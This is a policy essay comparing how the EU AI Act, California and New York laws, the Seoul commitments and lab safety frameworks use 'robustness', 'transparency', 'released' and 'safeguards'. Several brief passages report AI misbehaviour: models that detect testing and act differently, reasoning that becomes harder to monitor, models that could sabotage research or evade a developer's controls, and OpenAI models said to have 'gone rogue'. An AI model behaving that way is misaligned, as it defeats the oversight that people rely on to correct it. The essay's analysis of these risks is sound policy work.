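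Elsewhere the Act uses "lifetime", which may mean the same as "lifecycle" or only the period when a system is in use. If "lifecycle" also includes design and development, it is unclear what consistent performance would mean before the system is finished. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act exempts systems in development unless the developer tests them in real conditions. Even so, "lifecycle" could mean that providers have to consider robustness while they design the system, as well as when they test the finished one.

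### The most capable models have only one of the duties

Labs that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" under Article 55, but Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty of robustness. These labs must therefore protect their models against theft and against users who try to get round the safeguards, but they have no explicit duty to make sure the models cope with noisy or unfamiliar data. Research suggests that this matters for large models too. If another company builds a high-risk system on such a model, that company must deal with the problem under Article 15.

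Nolte and colleagues suggest that the omission may come from the political negotiations, since general-purpose models were not in the Commission's first draft and became a prominent issue only later.

They also ask whether an "adequate" level of cybersecurity in Article 55 is lower than an "appropriate" one in Article 15. That reading has some support in English dictionaries, where "adequate" can mean just good enough. But the difference may exist only in English, because the German text of the Act uses *angemessen* in both places, the French uses *approprié* in both, and all the official language versions count equally.

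### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can test for robustness in general. The tester first has to specify "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

The first is about which aspect of performance has to stay stable. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 images in the tumour example show a tumour. Two versions of the classifier both score 94% on clean images, where they find 90 of the 100 tumours, and both score 81% on images from the new scanner:

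| On 1,000 images from the new scanner (invented figures) | Tumours found | Healthy images read correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 81% |
| Version B | 50 of 100 | 760 of 900 | 81% |

Both versions lose 13 points of accuracy. Version A still finds as many tumours as before but raises more false alarms. Version B misses half the tumours. A company that reported only accuracy could present them as equally robust. Nolte and colleagues warn of this kind of "robustness hacking", choosing whichever metric makes a model look best.

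The second question is what kind of change the system has to withstand. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers used six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, to test a network that looked for kidney cancer in tissue samples. In the other, researchers trained a network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on an American collection as well to see whether it worked for a different population. Both studies used the same measure of performance, but a good result in one would reveal little about the danger examined in the other.

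Tamponi and colleagues say the choice reflects where each system is likely to be used, since tampering is a plausible risk for digital tissue samples and a change of population is the more obvious one for X-rays. This is reasonable, but the studies only show what two groups of researchers chose to test. A hospital might well want both tests for both systems.

Existing definitions are not much help. The technical report on neural networks that European standards bodies have adopted describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. Tamponi and colleagues would therefore organise European standards in layers:

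- General standards would set common terms and principles for all AI systems.
- Standards for a particular field, such as healthcare, would list the changes that a system there is likely to meet.
- An online collection of recommended tests and benchmarks would help providers choose among them. Providers could propose new methods and share their experience, so that the collection did not go out of date as quickly as a formal standard.

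The Commission's request to the standards bodies partly supports this plan, because it asks for specifications for particular uses where relevant. But the extra layers would add documents to write, and the standards bodies are already late with the general ones. The providers' contributions to the collection would also be informative only, so a company that followed them would not gain the presumption of legal compliance that a harmonised standard gives.

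### Does the law have to follow the researchers?

A lawyer could answer much of this by saying that Article 15 does not misuse "robustness". Courts interpret the terms of EU law by its own text and purpose, whatever the words mean in a laboratory. Nolte and colleagues accept this principle and follow it in their analysis. The split also leaves no obvious gap for high-risk systems, since a duty covers each of the classifier's two failures.

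The same reply applies to the Act's lack of detail. EU product law has long left such detail to standards bodies. An accuracy threshold written into the Act would have had to suit both tumour detection and hiring software, and would soon have been out of date.

iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a sample of the draft cybersecurity standard from May 2026, is evidence that this method can work. Nolte and colleagues had complained that "model flaws", a term in Article 15(5), has no established meaning in machine learning. The draft defines it as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits, which is close to the reading they proposed. It also includes organisational measures, which Article 15(5) leaves out. And it takes its definition of cybersecurity from the AI Act's Recital 76, which refers to malicious third parties, and not from the broader Cybersecurity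 Act.

Even so, the draft's introduction warns that attacks can compromise a system's "accuracy, robustness, security, and trustworthiness". This treats "robustness" much as researchers do, as something an attacker can damage. The draft also defines an adversarial example by its effect, as a slightly altered input that makes the system behave very differently. An accidental change could therefore, in principle, produce one.

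The reply is much weaker for robustness itself, because it depends on a standard that the committees have not finished.

### Where the standards stand

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, sets out the delays to the standards for high-risk AI systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had been published.

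Accuracy and robustness were first covered in a single draft but are now separate parts of a series on trustworthy AI. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2025) listed the draft, "Accuracy and robustness", as part 2 of the series, with comments due by January 2026. By July 2026, part 2 was about transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that accuracy is now part 4. Robustness is now part 5, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date.

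The two halves of the researchers' concept are therefore with different working groups and at different stages. The cybersecurity draft was out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh lists its publication date as 12 January 2027. The draft has clauses on which attacks to test, how much to assume the attacker knows, and what counts as a pass. The separate robustness project began three months after that draft went out, though its drafters may be able to reuse material from the earlier joint draft. An international standard on testing neural networks with statistical methods, in draft as of December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), might also help.

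Even a published standard does not immediately give a presumption of compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for reference in the EU's Official Journal.

The Digital Omnibus has extended the deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which would normally include the tumour classifier as a medical device. According to European Parliament Research, the amending law gives the late standards as one reason for the delay. If the robustness standard is still missing on those dates, providers will have to make their own case that a system is "as resilient as possible".

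Civil society has also objected to how the committees work. After a complaint in July 2025, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* announced an investigation into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts AI standards. The case record, published with a reply from the European Commission (2026), shows that the inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. But the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Copyright also restricts access to the finished standards, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, so a patients' group may have to pay to find out what "robust" means in practice.

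### Misunderstanding or unfinished definition?

The White Paper and the 2021 draft used "robustness" differently, which is good evidence that the term had more than one meaning before any dispute arose. But the Commission wrote both documents, so it was changing its own usage, probably knowingly. Recital 27 looks more like an editing mistake. It is less clear whether developers misread Article 15, and Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that the Act is too new to have produced data on how it works in practice.

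The choice of words affected what the law requires. It determines which certificates count towards which duty, and it allowed legislators to give labs a duty of cybersecurity without one of robustness. A robustness duty in the researchers' sense would have covered both. Legislators may have left robustness out on purpose or in haste, so the omission does not show that they misunderstood the term. The postponement is even weaker evidence of a misunderstanding, because nearly all the standards were late, including those on subjects with much clearer names.

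Slow committees and the EU's usual practice of leaving details to standards explain most of the uncertainty. A misunderstanding is more likely between companies and their customers. For example, a developer might test a classifier only against attacks and sell it as "robust", and a hospital might take this to mean it will work with a new scanner. Neither Nolte and colleagues nor Tamponi and colleagues report such a case.

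## "Transparency": explaining a model, informing users and reporting to the public

A company that sells a tumour classifier to European hospitals will have to state how accurate and robust the classifier is and what could make it less so. The AI Act calls this transparency, and it uses the same word for telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. California and New York use it for reports that labs post on their websites. Computer scientists often use it to mean that people can follow how a model gets from its input to its output. These meanings are easiest to distinguish by who learns something and what they learn.

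### Five audiences

Researchers take their meaning of "transparency" from explainable AI, the field that builds tools to show why a model produced an output. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) describes a model as transparent in the narrow technical sense if it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow. A short formula that predicts a country's population from past figures would qualify, but a neural network with millions of parameters would not. For networks, the field's tools generate explanations after the decision, and these can misrepresent how the network reached it.

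Article 13 of the AI Act is written for deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use a high-risk system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system's instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups of people. For systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duty starts in December 2027.

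Article 50 concerns people who may not realise that they are dealing with AI. Providers must ensure that these people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless it is obvious, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must also mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a "machine-readable format", which is meant for software rather than readers. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a separate code of practice on marking and labelling, which is easy to confuse with the "Transparency" chapter of the code for general-purpose models. A notice on the screen doesn't determine how a model will answer if somebody asks whether it is human. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a benchmark for those answers in June 2026, covering five languages.

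Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to give information mainly to authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must write technical documentation and provide it "upon request, to the AI Office and the national competent authorities". They must also inform companies that build products on the model, and give the public a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training".

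Two American state laws require developers to report to the public. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website a transparency report". The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

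### Transparency as a means

Gyevnar and colleagues argue that lawyers and explainability researchers differ over the nature and purpose of transparency, as well as its audience. Researchers treat transparency as a property of a model and an end in itself, necessary because modern models are complex. Lawyers treat it as a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable or protecting rights, in a setting that includes users, developers and the wider society. Gyevnar and colleagues call this difference the "transparency gap".

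They were writing about the Commission's 2021 draft, but the laws adopted since then support them. Article 13 measures transparency by what a deployer can do with the output. In the findings that open New York's law, legislators expect transparency to advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature adds that safety will depend on developers "taking due care" as well as on transparency.

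Gyevnar and colleagues are a little harsh on explainability research. As they acknowledge, part of the field designs explanations for laypeople, and many researchers cite a legal "right to explanation" as a reason for their work. Gyevnar and colleagues reply that these researchers use the law to justify aims the field already had. Whether an explanation helps anyone exercise a right is a separate question.

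### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone below 50. The average applicant scores 58 and one unlucky applicant scores 41. A feature-importance chart divides the difference of 17 points among the model's inputs:

| Input (invented figures) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Existing debts | −9 |
| Time at current address | −8 |
| Income | −2 |
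| Age of bank account | +2 |
| **Total** | **−17** |

The chart may accurately show how the model used each input, which a researcher would count as a success. But the applicant wants to know whether to challenge the refusal. The chart omits the recorded values, so the applicant cannot see that the bank has "three months" at the current address instead of the correct three years. It also gives no cut-off and does not name anyone who can reverse the decision. Recent immigrants have rarely lived anywhere in the country for long, but one person's chart cannot show whether the model marks them down as a group. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that different methods can produce very different explanations from the same data, so another tool might have put the address first.

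The chart is still somewhat useful because it might prompt the applicant to check the address. The bank could easily improve it by printing the recorded values and adding a counterfactual explanation, such as how much less debt the applicant would have needed to have to get the loan. But the applicant would still need somebody at the bank to hear the complaint.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and a right to contest them. Scholars have argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who feared an illusory right that would let a company keep making poor decisions as long as it provided explanations nobody could use. They also cite Emre Bayamlıoğlu, who starts from the right to contest and would judge transparency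 by how much it helps people contest decisions, a test the chart fails on its own.

EU law on explaining automated decisions has become clearer. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check in Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. Article 86 of the adopted AI Act also entitles people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. A bank could probably satisfy both requirements with a plainly worded letter, without a chart.

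### The documentation form

The bank's software may be built on a general-purpose model, whose maker has a different form to fill in. The EU code's transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, which has a column of tick boxes each for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers (companies that build on the model), but none for the public.

The AI Office can get more precise information about a model than national authorities or downstream companies can. It can learn the computing power used in training to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations, while national authorities get only the power of ten and downstream companies get nothing. It can also learn the number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream companies get only a range, the highest being "more than a trillion".

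Authorities can ask what the maker did to deal with bias in the training data, but downstream companies do not receive this information, and that difference is hard to defend. A company that builds credit-scoring software on the model would clearly have a use for it. The company can request further information that it needs to comply with the Act, and the maker should normally answer within 14 days, but the company has to know what to ask for.

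Authorities do not receive the form automatically either. According to the code's text on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, the AI Office must request information, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for items "strictly necessary" for the tasks at hand. The chapter does not require either side to announce a request.

### What California and New York make public

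Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer's transparency report only has to give the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers, which in New York means those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under their safety frameworks.

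The two states' laws are nearly identical, but they differ in one phrase about those frameworks. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as risk thresholds and cybersecurity, while New York requires it to describe "in detail how" it "handles" them. A lab can describe an approach by stating only general intentions, so New York's wording should give a regulator more grounds to object, though nobody has tested this yet.

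Both laws limit the risk summaries to catastrophic risk, so a report could comply without mentioning discrimination in lending. A lab need not tell the public about a dangerous model it uses internally until it decides to release it, but large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services or, in New York, to an office in the financial services department. They are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which developers can set themselves in California but must agree with the office in New York. New York exempts these filings from its public-records law.

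### One model, several audiences

Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the company at first withheld from the general public in September 2026, shows how these forms of transparency work together. Google published a safety and security report on the model. The other entries below are based on what the rules call for, because submissions to regulators are confidential. They assume that Argon took more than 10^26 operations to train, as a leading model of 2026 very probably did, and that Google follows the EU code it has signed.

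| Audience | What it receives about Argon |
|---|---|
| The public | Google's safety and security report, with a chapter on weapons; a summary of the training content |
| People using a chatbot built on it | Notice that they are dealing with AI |
| Companies building on it | A size range, input and output types, permitted uses, broad categories of training data |
| National authorities, on request | Much of the technical file, with some figures rounded |
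| AI Office, on request | Parameter count, computing power, energy use, reasons for the main design choices |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of any assessed catastrophic risk from Google's internal use of its frontier models |

None of these rules gives independent researchers access to the model's internal workings, so the oldest technical meaning of transparency has no row.

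California lets a developer publish the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card, instead of a separate report. These are the usual names for a lab's public account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Critics have accused labs of publishing some cards late or not at all. Even when a card appears on time, readers have to compare it with the statute to tell which passages the law required and which the lab volunteered.

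### Scoring what companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves. For six that did not, they gathered the information with help from AI agents and checked each item by hand.

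The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell how much of a good result comes from a model having seen the questions.

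The 17-point fall exaggerates how much more secretive companies have become. The new edition uses different indicators, several of which "raise the bar", according to the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The new edition also covers companies that earlier ones did not, including xAI. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

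The Index gives points only for public disclosure, so a lab could send the AI Office every item on the documentation form without gaining a point. Signatories of the EU code scored only slightly higher than other companies. A high score also does not mean that anyone can explain why a model rejected a particular loan application.

Training compute is one of the subjects companies were most opaque about. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that labs know this figure and could publish it at once. Ritchie quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that "the public deserves to know what is going on". The EU's AI Office can already ask labs for this figure.

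### The complaint and the case for confidentiality

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in drafting the EU code, objected to the third draft because it required companies to disclose only "contact details" and made meaningful information about data, models and governance optional. CAIDP asked the drafters to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". The draft did require documentation for authorities and downstream companies, so CAIDP was judging transparency by what the public would see.

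The final chapter kept the arrangement. Signatories must publish contact information so that the AI Office and downstream companies can request documents, and are "encouraged to consider" making those documents public. CAIDP's complaint therefore still holds for the chapter, but it is too strong for the EU rules as a whole, because the Act requires a public summary of training content and the code's safety chapter calls for makers of the most capable models to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

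The case for confidentiality rests on trade secrets and security. A rival could copy a training method from a full description, and an attacker could study an account of a model's safeguards. A lab will probably also be franker with a regulator if its competitors cannot read the answer. These are good reasons to withhold some information, but they do not apply equally to every item. Knowing how much energy a training run used would not help an attacker, although it might give a rival some idea of the run's scale.

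California handles the same concern differently. Developers must publish the required documents but may redact what is "necessary to protect" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This lets outsiders see that something is missing, which they can't do with most of the EU documentation because it is never made public.

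### When disclosure is not enough

Disclosing how a model works helps only if someone can understand what is disclosed. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, begins with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but it is a fairly simple statistical model that anyone with statistical training could assess if a court ordered disclosure. Rost argues that for the most capable models, even full access to the weights and training logs is not enough, partly because some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Rost compared only six arrangements for governing AI, was the sole rater, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

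Transparency has also taken on a newer technical meaning that has become important, which is how well others can monitor a model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another program can check those steps for signs of trouble. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, uses 25 expert interviews to examine how such oversight might weaken. The AI Security Institute published the report under the heading "Model Transparency". In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Transparency in this sense can decline even if no company conceals anything, and a duty to publish reports would not reverse the decline.

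### One possible misreading

CAIDP and the code's drafters meant different things by "transparency" in March 2025, before the text was final. But CAIDP had read the draft closely and understood it, so this was an open disagreement.

A more likely misreading appears in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a blog post that the human-rights group WITNESS wrote after the code was published. It welcomed "detailed, publicly accessible documentation of model architecture, design choices" and summaries of training data. The summaries are public. Under the code's transparency chapter, documentation of architecture and design choices goes to authorities, and some of the architecture documentation also goes to downstream companies, but there is no duty to publish any of it. WITNESS had complained in March about weak disclosure duties and may have believed that the final text had fixed them, or it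 may have worded the post loosely.

The misreading, if it was one, came too late to change the code. It might have made WITNESS less critical, but there is no evidence that it did. The choice of audience did affect the result, because a duty to be transparent to the public would have required a fourth column on the form. Commercial interests and the confidentiality rules already in the Act are enough to explain why the form has only three columns.

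The gap between lawyers and explainability researchers is harder to judge. Gyevnar and colleagues think some misunderstanding is inevitable, because courts have to adapt a scientific term to legal purposes, as they have done with "causation". They warn that legislators may expect too much of explanation tools and that researchers may think having a tool is enough to comply with the law, but they describe no bank or regulator that decided a case wrongly as a result. If they are right, a shared definition might not help much. It would be more useful for each rule to specify whom it is meant to inform, as the documentation form does in its columns.

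## "Released", "safeguards" and "voluntary": wording that decides whether a commitment was kept

A disclosure rule also has to specify when disclosure is due. On 25 March 2025 Google made its most capable model available to the public, and it published its first safety report on the model three weeks later. Critics accused Google of breaking an international pledge, but Google had called the release "experimental". Since then, OpenAI and a watchdog group have disagreed about which "safeguards" the company had promised for a new coding model, and American commentators have argued about whether the government's review of unreleased models is really "voluntary". These arguments are narrower than those over "safety" or "risk", because they are about whether somebody complied with a few sentences.

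### Gemini 2.5 Pro

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to a set of voluntary promises. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has four passages that matter here:

- The companies promise to "publicly report" what their models can do, their limitations, and their appropriate and inappropriate uses.
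- Under paragraph I, they assess a model's risks "before deploying" it and consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate".
- Under paragraph VII, they tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.
- Under paragraph VIII, they explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks.

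The text defines "frontier AI" but not "deploying". It sets the next summit, in France, as the deadline for publishing a safety framework, but gives no deadline for reporting on a model.

The dates below come from TIME and from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
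|---|---|
| 25 March | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a safety report |
| 16 April | Relabelled it a "preview" and published a short model card that did not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Added 17 pages on specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them |
| 29 August | Named several outside testers to TIME |

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch why the report was missing. Doshi said Google had already tested the model but was using a limited, experimental release to collect feedback, and would publish a model card at the production launch. Days earlier, however, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and posted that it wanted to get the model into "more people's hands asap".

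In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. They argued that a model is deployed "in every meaningful sense" once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. It acknowledged that the institute received the model only after the March release.

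The parliamentarians were clearly right about "deployed", since a release to hundreds of millions of people is not limited in any ordinary sense. But Google could have accepted their definition and still denied a breach, because Paragraph I requires a company to assess the risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, and the promise to report publicly has no deadline. The timeline the letter asked for would have made more difference.

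PauseAI's background paper partly concedes this. It accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I but of explicitly violating paragraph VIII, a charge that does not depend on what "deployed" means. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported in April that Google had not answered direct questions about whether British or American government evaluators had received the model. Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, but a company that leaves such a question unanswered for months has explained little.

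Google had also signed commitments at the White House in July 2023. According to Nolan and Kahn, it promised reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The "experimental" label could matter more here, because the duty applies only to public releases.

No official body ruled on the complaint. When an MP asked the British government in July 2025 whether Google had complied, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Clark did not say whether Google had done so.

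OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The Seoul text gives this argument some support, because it defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company's second-best model may therefore fall outside the commitments, however many people use it.

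### Two columns in OpenAI's framework

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model and the first that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own rules required. The relevant rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets them out in a table. The row for "High" cybersecurity reads roughly as follows:

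| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws |
| Associated risk | More cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can get round OpenAI's own controls |
| Safeguards | Protection against misuse for external deployment; protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

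Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Misuse safeguards stop people from using the model to do harm, while misalignment safeguards protect against harm the model might do on its own, such as sabotaging research inside the company.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), treating the model as High meant "activating the associated safeguards". To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and required some users to verify their identity. To guard against misalignment, it had a system that checked employees' use of the model after the fact. OpenAI admitted that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes, so it argued that the standard for misalignment did not apply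 rather than claiming to have met it.

OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

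The critics have the better reading, though the text is less clear than Calvin suggests. In the cybersecurity row, the last column, on safeguards, has its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy. Another part of the framework already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has long-range autonomy and High capability in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity row would largely repeat that rule. OpenAI's reading still has some basis, because the column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and the only risk in the row that comes from a misaligned model begins with the condition about autonomy.

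OpenAI's defence also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute benchmarks and its own experts' judgement. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, so it assumed as a precaution that the model had. It was also uncertain about autonomy, but there it assumed that the model lacked the capability. According to the system card, the US government's testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. This is a reason for caution, though it falls short of a cyberattack carried out without human direction.

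### When the law enforces a company's own text

If a safety framework is only company policy, the company can explain what it meant and critics can doubt the explanation. California's SB 53 changed this in January 2026 by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. To win a case against OpenAI, the state would have to show that the company failed to do something its framework required. A court would first have to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI's account of its intentions would be only one piece of evidence.

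The court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's note about the ambiguous wording explained the old rule or changed it. If it explained the rule, OpenAI may have complied all along. If it changed the rule, it probably came too late, since employees were presumably using the model before its release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. A safety framework does not closely match either situation, so it is hard to predict which principle the court would follow.

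California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation in February, and there is no known ruling. Later changes to the text matter more for future cases. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under the California law. The middle tier for cyberattacks uses much the same words as the old "High" level, but a general promise to reduce risks to "acceptable levels" has replaced the clause on misalignment safeguards. The new document covers internal use, but only "in some cases", and OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

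OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as company policy, including for practices it describes as going "beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). In February, it promised to clarify the disputed clause in a later version. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards and worked on that version.

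By then critics were questioning another of the framework's terms. In July, after OpenAI models had gone rogue, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to meet the criteria for "Critical" cybersecurity capability. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had also separated its legal document from its voluntary one. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" shortly before SB 53 took effect, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, which has an obvious stake in the argument, but SB 53 does give companies an incentive to do this. As with numerical risk tolerances, the law makes a precise promise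 riskier for a company than a vague one. New York's demand for more detail may limit this.

There is also a case for letting companies write the rules. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but would give the job to an independent body of experts under government oversight, as in American accounting.

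### Who checks whether companies comply

More precise wording would not prevent every dispute, because even a clear numerical threshold can leave room for disagreement about which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

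Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told The Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but Google had not confirmed it.

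Systematic evidence on compliance is scarce. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited. The Midas Project records apparent violations, but this does not show how often companies keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues marked companies down for vague wording, but they scored only the promises, not whether companies kept them.

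Anyone scoring compliance would need a rule for vague wording. Google would get full marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro if the test were whether it had published a report, but none if the test were whether a report was available on the day the public got the model. The Seoul text does not determine which test is right. A fair study would probably have to report both results or treat the commitment as too vague to score.

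### A voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

Governments also use wording that leaves room for dispute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing powerful AI models before release. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies would first build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review and, if it did, give the government access to it.

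An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. The signed order cut this to 30 and added a clause saying that it did not create a mandate, according to Just Security. Read literally, the clause lets a developer refuse without breaking any rule. An early analysis in Lawfare called the provision "conspicuously hands-off".

The word "voluntary" also helped keep the order lawful. According to another article in Just Security, the administration would have needed either existing statutory authority, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress to impose a licensing system.

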